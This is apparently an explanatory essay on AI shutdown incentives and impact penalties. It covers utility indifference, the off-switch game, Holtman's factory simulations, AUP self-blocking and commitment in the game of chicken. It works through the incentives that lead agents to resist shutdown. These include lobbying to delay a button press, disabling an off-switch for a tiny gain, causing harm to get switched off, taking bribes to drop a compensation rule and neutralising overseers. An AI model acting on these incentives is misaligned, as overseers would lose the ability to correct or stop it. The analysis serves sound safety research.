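The agent works against the button if the compensation c is below 7.75 and tries to get it pressed if c is above 10.25. It leaves the button alone only between those values, and the range narrows as the agent has to give up less to manipulate the button. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any such manipulative action, some level of compensation is low enough, or high enough, to make it worthwhile. They consider excessive compensation potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

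In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this goal could be implemented through reinforcement learning, would avoid some dangerous incentives to gather power, and would provide a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. They also argue that the problem of AIs manipulating people into shutting them down can be overcome.

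To avoid having to guess c, Soares and colleagues let the agent calculate the payment. If U_N is the utility of its normal goal and U_S rewards shutting down properly, the agent's utility is:

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f, if somebody does

where f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

The term f compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses and subtracts what it expects to gain from U_S, so its expected utility is the same whether or not somebody presses the button. Both expectations depend on the agent's first action. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button and that it will not give up any utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

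### The agent that arranges its own shutdown

The compensating term f gives the agent a new incentive to get itself shut down. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss has a utility of 10 for the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm beforehand that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. Since f gives a press the same value, the agent expects a utility of 10 from building the arm, and therefore builds it.

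Here the agent gains by binding its future self. The arm must be in place before the coin lands, and it shuts the agent down in half the cases. The arm is harmless, but an agent that could not reach its button might commit in advance to acting destructively after any bad news, so that its programmers would shut it down. It would also have a reason to remove any mechanism that shuts it down after good news. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve this problem.

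Soares and colleagues were less hopeful about a second fault. Suppose the agent can gain 0.01 of normal utility through an action that also destroys its ability to shut down properly, which is worth 1,000 under U_S. If somebody presses the button, U_S is lower by 1,000, but the expected U_S that f subtracts is also lower by 1,000, so the two changes cancel out and the gain of 0.01 decides the agent's choice. The agent will not resist a press, but it also won't give up any normal utility to preserve the button's effect. They prove that this holds however small the gain and however large the loss.

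Disabling its off-switch irreversibly commits an agent to staying on, but it need not reduce the agent's other options. An empowerment measure would register at most a small loss, since the agent can no longer reach the off state. The agent's attainable utility for most ordinary goals would stay the same or rise. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) would penalise a rise if its simulations predicted a shutdown that no longer happens.

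Soares and colleagues, writing before AUP, also doubted that explicit penalties for deceiving programmers or blocking the button could solve the problem. They argued that an agent that still has a reason to resist will search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition does not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. This objection applies less directly to AUP, which does not need a definition of tampering, but AUP still leaves the agent's reason to stay on in place and only penalizes acting on it.

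### Uncertainty about the goal

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reward structure in which an agent would benefit from keeping its off-switch. Their robot tries to do what a human values but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth either 10 or −8 to the human, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the plan's value and always chooses sensibly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot keeps its off-switch working. If the human presses the switch with probability 0.5 whatever the plan is worth, waiting is worth only 0.5, so the robot bypasses the switch. If the plan is instead worth 8 or −10, acting is worth −1 on average and waiting for the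 same human is worth −0.5, so the robot switches itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty about the plan's value and on the human's competence.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that designers most need an off-switch when they have made a mistake, and that the mistake may be in the robot's model of what people value. In Carey's games, the robot's reward function has a sign error with probability 0.1. In half of those cases, the robot does something that leaves the human 50 worse off, whatever the human tells it. These cases alone lower the human's expected result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases.

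Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction raises the human's expected result to 0.9 if the robot cannot avoid the state in which the instruction works. If the robot can avoid that state, it does so when it is faulty. Carey then tries rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes it shut down even when its reward function is correct, so the human gets nothing.

Suppose that on reaching the button, the robot receives a reward equal to what it would have earned afterward. This makes it indifferent to shutdown once it is there, but does not stop it from going around the button. The robot accepts shutdown if going around yields slightly less reward, and goes around if that yields slightly more, for instance because it can reuse the button's hardware. Carey points out that the same game describes a robot that can remove the actuators it would use to shut itself down.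 By removing them, the robot in effect becomes one without a button.

Carey calls this a very naive version of indifference, and Soares and colleagues' version does account for the agent's first action. But both sources agree that a small gain elsewhere is enough to outweigh the button. Making the robot exactly indifferent at all times does not help either, because its choice is then often undefined. If it broke every tie by deferring to the human, it would defer whenever shutdown was possible and lose the autonomy it was built to have.

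### Simulated buttons

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulated these incentives in a toy model of a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car. The agent can predict everything, and in each step it can either build 10 cars or build 9 and lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

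Without correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At a reward of 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2 it built cars and left the button alone, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. These runs reproduce the dilemma of fixed compensation. When Holtman had the agent calculate its own compensation at the moment of the press, it stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power he showed.

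The agent could still have other reasons to press or disable the button. In another simulation, doing either at the third step multiplied that step's output by a factor. When the factor was 0.98 or 0.99, the agent left the button alone. At exactly 1, it was indifferent between leaving, pressing and disabling the button. At 1.01, a gain of 1 per cent in that one step, it would press or disable the button, and the two were equally good.

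Holtman proposes building the button so that pressing or disabling it always uses resources the agent could put into making cars. He suggests, for example, a system that stops the agent unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The approach works only if the designers have anticipated the ways an agent could profit from the button.

The compensated agent also neglected abilities it would need after the button was pressed. In one run, a process was going to destroy its ability to build electric cars at step 10, and the agent didn't prevent this, though it could have done so at step 3 by giving up one car. After people pressed the button, the agent made electric cars for a few steps and then did nothing for the rest of the run. Before the press, the agent plans as though the press will never come, so it assigns no value to protecting an ability that only matters afterwards.

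Holtman fixed this by deducting 10,000 whenever the agent's attainable utility for its post-press goal fell below 5. The agent then gave up the car and kept the ability. Like the penalty that favours breaking a vase, this deduction depends on the level of an option, but it applies when the agent can do too little rather than too much. It penalises the agent for disabling the abilities it needs for correction, though the designer must first specify which abilities those are.

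Holtman also tested whether the agent would remove its own compensation rule if a visitor offered it extra petrol cars. The agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6, then went back to lobbying for delay. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could make an agent build elaborate defences against unlikely accidents, such as meteorite strikes, and would make it easy to blackmail with threats to alter its reward function.

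Holtman argues that part of Soares and colleagues' negative result comes from placing the agent's utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing can change it. He puts the reward function inside the world and proves that his agent, with the added floor, is corrigible in a broad class of environments. The proof assumes that the agent can always preserve its reward function without giving up utility, so it excludes cases where the visitor's bribes succeed. For machines that the agent builds, he relies partly on his expectation that the agent will have an incentive to keep them under control. He also reports that he later found an agent that met all the listed requirements but was still less correctable than one would like.

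### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, restates the case for expecting agents to have an incentive to disable their off-switch. It treats the human power to stop an agent as an expected loss on almost any goal. If people override the agent with probability v, and an override would lose it L on average, the expected loss is v × L. For a goal worth 100, with v = 0.05 and L = 80, the expected loss is 4. Halving the chance of an override is then worth 2 to the agent, so it gains from any method of doing so that loses it less than 2.

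Clark limits the claim to agents that treat their goal and their competence as settled, and so see no value in being corrected. Clark concedes that these conditions make the claim nearly true by definition. Clark also cites earlier theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that meet mild conditions on patience and on how finely they distinguish between outcomes. Such agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button even when this requires significant sacrifices, and more patient agents will make larger ones.

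The newer part of the argument concerns an agent whose goal really is human welfare. That agent cannot gain by destroying humanity, but it might gain by neutralising the few people who can override it. If it adds up everyone's welfare and only the overseers are harmed, the harm is a tiny part of the total. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, the harm deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal the agent would recover by neutralising them. With one overseer per million people, the agent would gain if it recovered more than a millionth of its goal.

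The conclusion does not follow if the goal treats people's control over their own government as part of everyone's welfare, or forbids manipulation outright. It also does not follow if the agent values being corrected, as the robot in the off-switch game does. The argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common agents with settled goals will be.

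AUP penalizes evading the override, at least where its simulations register the difference, and the agent compares this penalty with v × L. A large enough level penalty makes L negative. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step from its task and is penalized 0.67 per step for the options it has. Being switched off for good then spares it a net loss of 0.57 per step, or a discounted total of 142.5 at γ = 0.996. Clark's argument therefore no longer gives this agent a reason to make an override less likely, and the agent instead has a reason to make one more likely. If it cannot switch itself off, doing harm may be the surest way to get people to switch it off.

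## A robot that blocks one of its own moves

AUP heavily penalizes an agent for disabling itself, but smaller restrictions can still be worth the penalty. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference ten years earlier, gave an example in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* in July 2020. His AUP robot does better by temporarily blocking one of its own moves, even though it never intended to make that move.

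### Two buttons and two routes

The robot is on a grid and can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. It gets a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button, which is eight moves from its starting square. A red button does nothing for the robot's task. The penalty has a single auxiliary goal, with a reward of p the first time the robot stands on the red button. The red button is three squares south of the midpoint of the direct route to the blue button, so it is seven moves from both the start and the blue button.

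When the robot is n moves from the red button, its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is pγⁿ. If it goes to a square m moves from the button, it incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|, because it would have stayed n moves away if it had done nothing. Armstrong leaves out the scaling and the penalty weight λ, so p alone sets the penalty's weight.

The first four moves of the direct route take the robot from seven moves away to three. Each move raises its attainable utility, so all the differences have the same sign and the middle terms cancel:

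p(γ⁶ − γ⁷) + p(γ⁵ − γ⁶) + p(γ⁴ − γ⁵) + p(γ³ − γ⁴) = p(γ³ − γ⁷)

The last four moves take it back to seven and add the same amount again. The short route is therefore worth

rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)

The robot can also go the long way round, which takes 46 moves and keeps it well clear of the red button. But walking away from the button lowers its attainable utility, and AUP penalises that too. The robot gets as far as 30 moves from the button before it comes back to seven, so the long route is worth

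rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)

This option has a smaller penalty than the short route only if γ is below about 0.84, although Armstrong presents it as the option with less reward and less penalty. With γ that low, discounting over 46 steps leaves almost none of the reward.

Now suppose that the robot has a free action, one that takes no time, which blocks its own move south for the next T turns, where T is more than 30. The quickest way to the red button is then to walk to the square where the branch begins, wait for the block to end and go south three times, T + 3 turns in all. Blocking the move lowers the attainable utility from pγ⁷ to pγᵀ⁺³, and the robot incurs a penalty for that once. It can then walk straight to the blue button without any further penalty, because the time it needs to reach the red button depends on the block and no longer on where it is standing. Once there, it does nothing,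 which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. The block is worth

rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γᵀ⁺³)

Staying at the start is worth 0, so the block beats staying whenever γr is greater than p.

### How much the block saves

With r = 1 and p = 0.5, the totals are:

| Plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.180 | 0.885 |
| Long route | −0.428 | 0.437 |
| 31-turn block, then short route | 0.205 | 0.812 |
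| 12-turn block, then short route | 0.294 | 0.887 |

Armstrong claims that blocking the move is worth more than either route. For a 31-turn block, this is true only if γ is below about 0.91. The values of r and p do not affect that limit, since the robot collects the same reward with or without the block and both penalties are proportional to p. It makes little difference to a patient robot whether the red button is three moves away or seven, so the penalty for walking past it is small. The block puts the button 27 turns further away, which is a bigger change, and at γ = 0.99 it incurs a larger penalty than the walk.

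A shorter block removes the limit. The robot only needs one that lasts until its position has stopped mattering. When it reaches the blue button after eight moves, it is four moves from the branch, so the block must have at least four turns left to run, which makes 12. The robot then incurs a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵) for blocking the move and nothing afterwards. Compared with the short route alone, it gains

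pγ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴)

which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 the gain is only 0.002, but it never disappears. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore sound for patient robots as well, provided that they can choose how long the block lasts.

His sums discount the reward but not the penalties. Discounting the penalties too lowers the walk's total penalty, because the robot incurs most of them later. The robot then does better with the 31-turn block only if γ is below about 0.87, but it still does better with the 12-turn block at every γ. The 12-turn block is also better if the designer restores AUP's scaling. At γ = 0.9, the robot then incurs 0.84λ if it walks without the block and 0.57λ with the 12-turn block.

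Simulating further ahead, which made AUP work in the off-switch experiments, doesn't help either. Suppose the designer's model simulates eight idle turns after each action before comparing attainable utilities. A 12-turn block has nearly run out by then, so it does little to reduce the robot's penalties. But a 20-turn block has the same effect that a 12-turn block had without the longer simulation, and it incurs the same penalty. As a commenter on Armstrong's post points out, this form of AUP adds no extra discount for the simulated wait, so the longer simulation doesn't shrink the penalties either.

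### The block under other penalties

Under an increase-only penalty, the robot incurs no penalty for blocking the move. It also avoids the penalty of p(γ³ − γ⁷) for approaching the red button. As the block runs down, the robot's attainable utility recovers, but it would have recovered just as much if the robot had stood still, so under the stepwise baseline the recovery never counts as a gain. At γ = 0.9, the totals are:

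| Penalty | Short route | 12-turn block | 31-turn block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change, absolute | 0.180 | 0.294 | 0.205 |
| Change, increase-only | 0.305 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Change, decrease-only | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.205 |

The increase-only robot keeps the whole discounted reward, 0.9⁸ = 0.430, and no other plan can do better at any γ. It also has no reason to keep the block short, because under its penalty a permanent ban on moving south is worth exactly as much as a temporary one. A robot that could break its southward motor more easily than pause it would therefore break it. Under the absolute penalty, each extra blocked turn lowers the plan's value slightly, and at γ = 0.9 a permanent ban is worth 0.191, compared with 0.294 for a 12-turn block.

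The decrease-only penalty works best here. The robot incurs the full penalty for the block and saves only the penalty for walking away from the red button, so even the 12-turn block is worthwhile only if γ is below about 0.89. But this penalty also lets an agent disable its off-switch without being penalized, which is a worse fault than the self-blocking it discourages.

The robot has a stronger incentive to restrict itself if the baseline is the starting state or a robot that never acted. It then incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γ⁷| at every step it spends n moves from the red button. These penalties come to 0.468 over the short route when added up by Armstrong's method. That is more than the reward is worth, so the robot would rather stay at home. A restriction that kept the red button exactly seven turns away would remove the penalty and leave the robot with a total of 0.430. Armstrong notes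 that a robot that could easily restrict itself like this would do so.

The robot would not block the move in any of these cases if it had no task, because it would incur a penalty or, at best, break even. So AUP passes Krakovna and colleagues' zero-reward test, which the level penalty on empowerment fails. The robot has an incentive to block the move only when it has somewhere to go and the way there leads past something the penalty covers. Designers build robots to do tasks, so the test misses the case that matters here.

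### A choice the robot would never have made

People often restrict their own choices because they expect to choose badly. A smoker, for example, throws away a full packet to change what he will do that evening. Armstrong's robot, by contrast, was never going to press the red button, and it walks the same eight squares with or without the block. The block changes only what the robot could have done on the way, and the robot gains because the penalty depends on those possibilities.

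Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its later choices. He thinks this matters because someone else can exploit it. If another party controlled the block, at γ = 0.9 the robot would give up as much as 0.294 − 0.180 = 0.114 in reward for a 12-turn restriction that does not change its path. It would make the same trade again on the next errand that took it past a red button.

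The term "time inconsistency" usually describes an agent that changes its plan as time passes, which some ways of discounting cause. Lattimore and Hutter use it this way in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). In a typical case from Gul and Pesendorfer's *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), people choosing in advance between a small early reward and a larger later one take the larger, but they take the small one when it is available at once. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

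The robot discounts every step at the same rate, predicts its own moves correctly and sticks to its plan. It fits Armstrong's definition because it wants to restrict itself. Economists have found several reasons why an agent might want that, including a lack of self-control. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) describes an agent that gives extra weight to the present and knows it. Such an agent can prefer a tax that lowers all its own payoffs, because the tax weakens the temptation to stop too early. An agent that believes itself to be time-consistent would never prefer such a tax, so a willingness to pay for worse payoffs can reveal that someone expects to lack self-control. A tax is not quite the same as a blocked move, but an observer who saw the robot accept a loss to restrict itself might make a similar inference and wrongly conclude that it expected to press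 the red button against its own plan.

Other models come closer to the robot, because in them an option can do harm without anyone choosing it. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), *Temptation and Self-Control*, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but will be tempted by the hamburger at noon. Each meal x has a value u(x) if she is committed to it in advance, and a pull v(x) at the moment of choice. A menu is then worth

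max over x of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y of v(y)

Let u be 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 and 3 respectively. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to her. One that serves both is worth 10 − 3 = 7. She orders the vegetarian meal at both restaurants, but at the second she has to resist the hamburger. Her preferences do not change between morning and noon, so she is consistent by the usual definition. She would still give up as much as 3 to have the hamburger taken off the menu.

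The robot feels no temptation, so an extra option must harm it in some other way. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) models people who want fewer options because they will compare what they chose with what they could have chosen. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) consider a doctor whom others will judge with hindsight. She can offer an established treatment, a standard one and an experimental one. She learns something about the patient from tests, but not enough to be sure which treatment will turn out best. Including the experimental treatment raises the medical benefit she expects from 6 to 6.5. It also raises, from 2 to 3.5, the amount by which she expects to fall short of the choice that hindsight would favour. If K is the weight she gives to this shortfall, having all three treatments available is worth 6.5 − 3.5K to her and having only the first two is worth 6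 − 2K, so she prefers to leave out the experimental treatment when K is above 1/3.

In Cheung and Wang's model, this scrutiny affects which treatments the doctor wants available but not which one she picks from those she has, because the hindsight standard is the same whatever she picks. An option penalty can affect the robot's choice of actions, because its attainable utility changes with every step. The penalty can alter the robot's route or keep it at home, as it does under the starting-state baseline. Blocking the move removes this influence and any caution the designer hoped it would produce along the way.

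### Where the fault lies

In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong concluded that the inconsistency comes from the optimisation inside the penalty. The penalty involves optimisation because attainable utility is defined by the best that the agent could do with the actions it has. The other explanation he considered was the stepwise baseline, which starts afresh every turn.

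He starts with what the penalty depends on: the environment, the current state, a comparison state and the agent's set of available actions. Suppose the penalty did not depend on the available actions. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, nothing the agent does affects the comparison state, so the penalty would be an ordinary function of the current state. With the stepwise baseline, it would be a function of the current and previous states. In both cases the agent would be maximising a fixed reward, so it could not gain by giving up actions, because it could still follow any plan open to an agent with fewer actions.

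For example, the designer could penalise the robot for changes in its distance from the red button on a map. Blocking the move south doesn't change the map, so the robot would gain nothing from it. But distance on a map doesn't measure what the robot can do. Attainable utility, reachability and empowerment measure an agent's options because each takes a maximum over the agent's possible behaviour. If Armstrong is right, a designer cannot remove the fault from any of them without also losing what made them attractive, which is that they measure options.

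Armstrong added a caveat that weakens his result. We can also describe the robot's loss of an action as a move into a new state, identical to the old one except that moving south now has the same effect as standing still. The set of actions never changes in this description, so the robot is formally time-consistent, but it would still put itself into that state for the same reason as before. He concluded that maximising a reward is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

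Rohin Shah, who summarised the example for the Alignment Newsletter, explained that impact measures such as AUP depend on what the agent could have done otherwise, which gives the agent an incentive to change those alternatives. Shah observed that AUP's reward normally depends only on the state of the world, and that agents with such rewards are typically time-consistent. Armstrong's example is an exception because it places the block outside the modelled world. If the model includes the block, the state must have a variable that records whether the robot has restricted itself, and the robot's reward then depends on that variable. Shah thought that, intuitively, we don't want it to.

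In Shah's version, whether we call the robot inconsistent depends on how we write the model. That label matters less than the robot's incentive to block the move, which is the same however we write the model.

The first of two objections in a reader's comment under *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* was that free actions of this kind may not exist. The commenter argued that a robot that breaks its own legs changes the world, and that a model that omits this is wrong for reasons that have little to do with the penalty. This is a fair criticism of the word "free", but the example doesn't depend on the action being free. At γ = 0.9, a robot facing the absolute penalty would still block the move if doing so reduced its reward by up to 0.114.

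The other objection was that the result depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could calculate it as though the robot had never restricted itself, so the block would not reduce the penalty. That would work, but an evaluator who ignores the block must also ignore broken wheels, since both are restrictions that the robot has placed on itself. AUP would then no longer penalise a robot for wrecking itself, and only the lost task reward would discourage it. The evaluator could try to ignore blocked moves and count broken wheels, but disconnecting the southward motor is partly a blocked move and partly damage.

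If the evaluator does take restrictions into account, the robot must have some way to report them. The same reader suggested that it could then report much more, such as a promise always to follow the plan with the smallest penalty that still achieves its goals. An evaluator who believed this would stop counting the red button as something the robot could reach. In Armstrong's example, the promise would reduce the robot's penalty by as much as a permanent ban on going south, but it would change only the evaluator's opinion of the robot. The promise would be worth 0.191 at γ = 0.9 under the absolute penalty, slightly more than the short route, and the full 0.430 under the increase-only penalty.

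### When designers want a narrower robot

Another comment on Armstrong's first post argued that self-restriction is sometimes good. If an agent has to gain some power to do its job, it may give up a little reward to gain that power in a narrow, specialised form, and its designers would want it to. Suppose a robot has to open one cupboard and the only key is a master key. Under a penalty for gains in options, it might file the key down until it opens only that cupboard. Like Armstrong's robot, it has restricted itself to reduce a penalty, and this restriction makes the building safer.

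AUP's supporters could say the same of the blocked move. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which Turner first proposed AUP, distinguishes actions that commit an agent by shrinking the range of outcomes it can attain from actions that enlarge that range. The block shrinks the range because, while it lasts, the robot cannot press the red button even if its goal turns out to be faulty. The robot also passes the button during this time, when an unrestricted robot would be closest to it. A designer worried about the red button might have installed the block herself.

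The filed key offers protection even if the robot later acquires a bad goal, because it still won't open other doors. A promise offers no such protection, because a robot with a bad goal is the one most likely to break it. A software block falls between the two, depending on whether the robot can lift it. If the evaluator took the robot's word, the penalty would be the same in all three cases. The commenter thought that solving this problem would also bring researchers much closer to dealing with agents that build another machine to get around a penalty.

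A reliable block stops the robot from making any move south, including moves that somebody might need, even though the auxiliary goal concerns only the red button. If a person falls ill at the southern end of the building during the 31 turns, the robot cannot go to help, and the penalty for the block does not account for this.

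## Commitments that change what other parties do

Armstrong's robot gained by blocking its own move because the block lowered its penalty, whether or not anyone else knew about it. An agent that deals with other parties can gain by giving up choices even without a penalty, because the others respond by acting differently. An option penalty can strengthen or weaken the incentive to give up choices, depending on how the designer measures options.

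### Schelling's house buyer

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller knows this. If the buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

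The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, as Schelling says, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller must also believe that the bet is binding. Even then, he may find a way around it. He could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing.

The buyer must also commit first. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, the bet only prevents a sale. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where each offer becomes final when its author signs it. The letters can cross in the post and leave both parties bound to incompatible prices.

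People disagree about how well this describes real negotiations. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled seeing his ideas continually confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that his approach misrepresents the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, two of the cases he used to justify it. But an artificial agent that maximises expected reward is closer than most governments to the bargainer Schelling assumed, though the people it deals with may not be.

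### The game of chicken

Schelling also mentions a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver has to yield. This is a version of the game of chicken, in which two cars drive straight at each other and each driver chooses whether to swerve. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
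| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose they choose at the same moment and the other driver swerves with probability q. The agent's expected payoff is then 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from swerving and 4q from going straight. These are equal when q = 1/2. If both drivers swerve with probability 1/2, neither can do better by changing, each expects a payoff of 2, and they crash a quarter of the time.

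Now suppose the agent locks its steering wheel straight while the other driver watches. The other driver gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if they crash, so he swerves and the agent gets 4. The agent has one option instead of two, but it now determines what the other driver does, which it could not do when they chose simultaneously. The other driver's payoff falls from 2 to 1, although he no longer risks a crash.

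The gain from 2 to 4 depends on what the drivers expected of each other beforehand. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyses a similar game in which two people can each claim an asset or defer. If both think of the asset as belonging to the first person, the first claims it and the second defers, with no need for a commitment. If they have no such understanding and both randomise, each expects a payoff of 0. Likewise, if everyone already expects the agent to go straight in chicken, it gets 4 without locking the wheel. If everyone expects it to swerve, it gets 1, and locking the wheel raises its payoff to 4.

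### Adding an option penalty

An agent that can steer in two ways has 1 bit of empowerment, and once it locks the steering wheel it has 0 bits. A penalty on the level of empowerment therefore makes locking the wheel more attractive, even though doing so gives the agent more influence over what the other party does. This is an inference from the definitions, since Schelling wrote about commitment long before anyone proposed option penalties.

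Attainable utility can give the opposite result. AUP normally uses auxiliary goals, but a designer can also apply the penalty to the agent's own goal. The agent's attainable utility for its own payoff is 2 before it locks the wheel and 4 afterwards, so the lock counts as a gain in power. With λ = 0.5, no scaling and no discounting, the totals for one encounter are:

| Penalty | Wheel free | Wheel locked | Gain from locking |
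|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Level of empowerment | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Loss of empowerment | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain in attainable utility for own payoff | 2 | 3 | 1 |

At this weight, the agent locks the wheel in every case. The penalty on attainable utility would stop it only at λ above 1, and the penalty on lost empowerment only at λ above 2. No increase in the level penalty would stop it.

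The figure of 4 assumes that the designer's model predicts how the other driver will react to what he sees the agent do. If the model instead assumes that he swerves half the time whatever he sees, the agent's expected value for going straight is 0.5 × 4 = 2, the same as before, so the penalty is 0.

The figure of 1 bit counts only the choice between steering and going straight. It leaves out the choice of whether to use the lock, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to commit generally empowers the agent that has it. Suppose the designer measures only the agent's influence on the other driver's move. An agent that can only steer at the last moment has 0 bits. An agent that can visibly lock the wheel, either straight or to one side, can make the other driver swerve or go straight, so it has 1 bit. Once it has used the lock, it has 0 bits again. A level penalty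 on this measure would discourage an agent from acquiring a lock but encourage an agent that already had one to use it.

The effect of a penalty can also depend on the kind of commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" commitments, which remove actions, from "soft" ones, which change the incentives for taking them. The locked wheel is a hard commitment, while the house buyer's bet is soft because he can still pay $17,000 if he is willing to lose another $5,000. The bet leaves his empowerment unchanged, so a level penalty gives him no extra reason to make it. If an agent could get the same result with a bet or by destroying its steering, the level penalty would favour destroying the steering. Attainable utility for the agent's own payoff rises with either commitment, since both improve the outcome it can expect.

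### When the commitment fails

Suppose the other driver sees and believes the lock with probability p. Otherwise he thinks the agent is bluffing, goes straight and they crash. Locking the wheel is worth 4p to the agent, compared with 2 for leaving it free. Without a penalty, the agent locks the wheel if p is above 0.5. With a level penalty of λ = 0.5 per bit, leaving the wheel free is worth only 1.5, so the agent locks it if p is above 0.375. It accepts up to a 62.5 per cent chance of crashing to avoid having options. If λ is above 2, it would lock the wheel even if nobody could see the lock and a crash was certain.

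Artificial agents could try to make their commitments believable by showing each other their source code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this fails if someone can alter the code afterwards or if the other party cannot inspect all of it. Agents can also try to seem reckless. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 in charge of rival states in simulated nuclear crises, and found explicit reasoning about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of games, depending on the model. Gemini most often tried to profit from seeming unpredictable, but its erratic behaviour created distrust and worked less well than Claude's approach. These were simulations, and reasoning about a commitment is much easier than making a binding one.

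If both drivers can lock their wheels, the outcome can be worse than if neither could. Suppose they decide simultaneously whether to lock, and play as before if neither does. If each locks with probability s, locking is worth 4(1 − s) and leaving the wheel free is worth s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s. These are equal at s = 2/3, where each driver expects 1.33 instead of 2. The chance of a crash rises from 25 to 47 per cent.

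A level penalty on both drivers makes this worse, because it lowers the value of keeping the wheel free by λ. The two choices are then equally good at s = (2 + λ)/3. At λ = 0.5, each driver locks with probability 5/6 and the chance of a crash rises to about 70 per cent. At λ above 1, each driver does better by locking whatever the other does, so they always crash. At λ below 1, one driver could lock and the other hold back if both knew whose turn it was. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of a "commitment race", in which several parties rush to make commitments that may be incompatible.

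Even a commitment that works at first can become harmful when circumstances change. The other car's brakes and steering might fail after the agent has locked its wheel, or a child might run into the road. The agent could fit the lock with a hidden release, but a level penalty would penalise it for keeping that option. A visible release would also make the lock less convincing because, as Schelling notes, any loophole the threatened party can see weakens a threat. After a threat has failed, both parties would like to undo it, but they may be unable to agree on how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes.

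*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation more credible, but there would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered. The paper also observes that some commitments may be believable only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them over to AI agents.

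An agent's off-switch is a loophole in its commitment to carry out a threat, because the threatened party may wait for people to stop the agent first. The agent could then gain by disabling the switch, even if it had no other objection to being shut down. A penalty on attainable utility reflects this gain only if the model predicts that the other party will give in once the switch is disabled.

### Threats and promises

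Having fewer options can also make an agent less dangerous to others. Schelling observes that companies have a legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend them money or sign contracts with them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that commitment is neither good nor bad in itself, since people can use it to coerce others or to cooperate with them.

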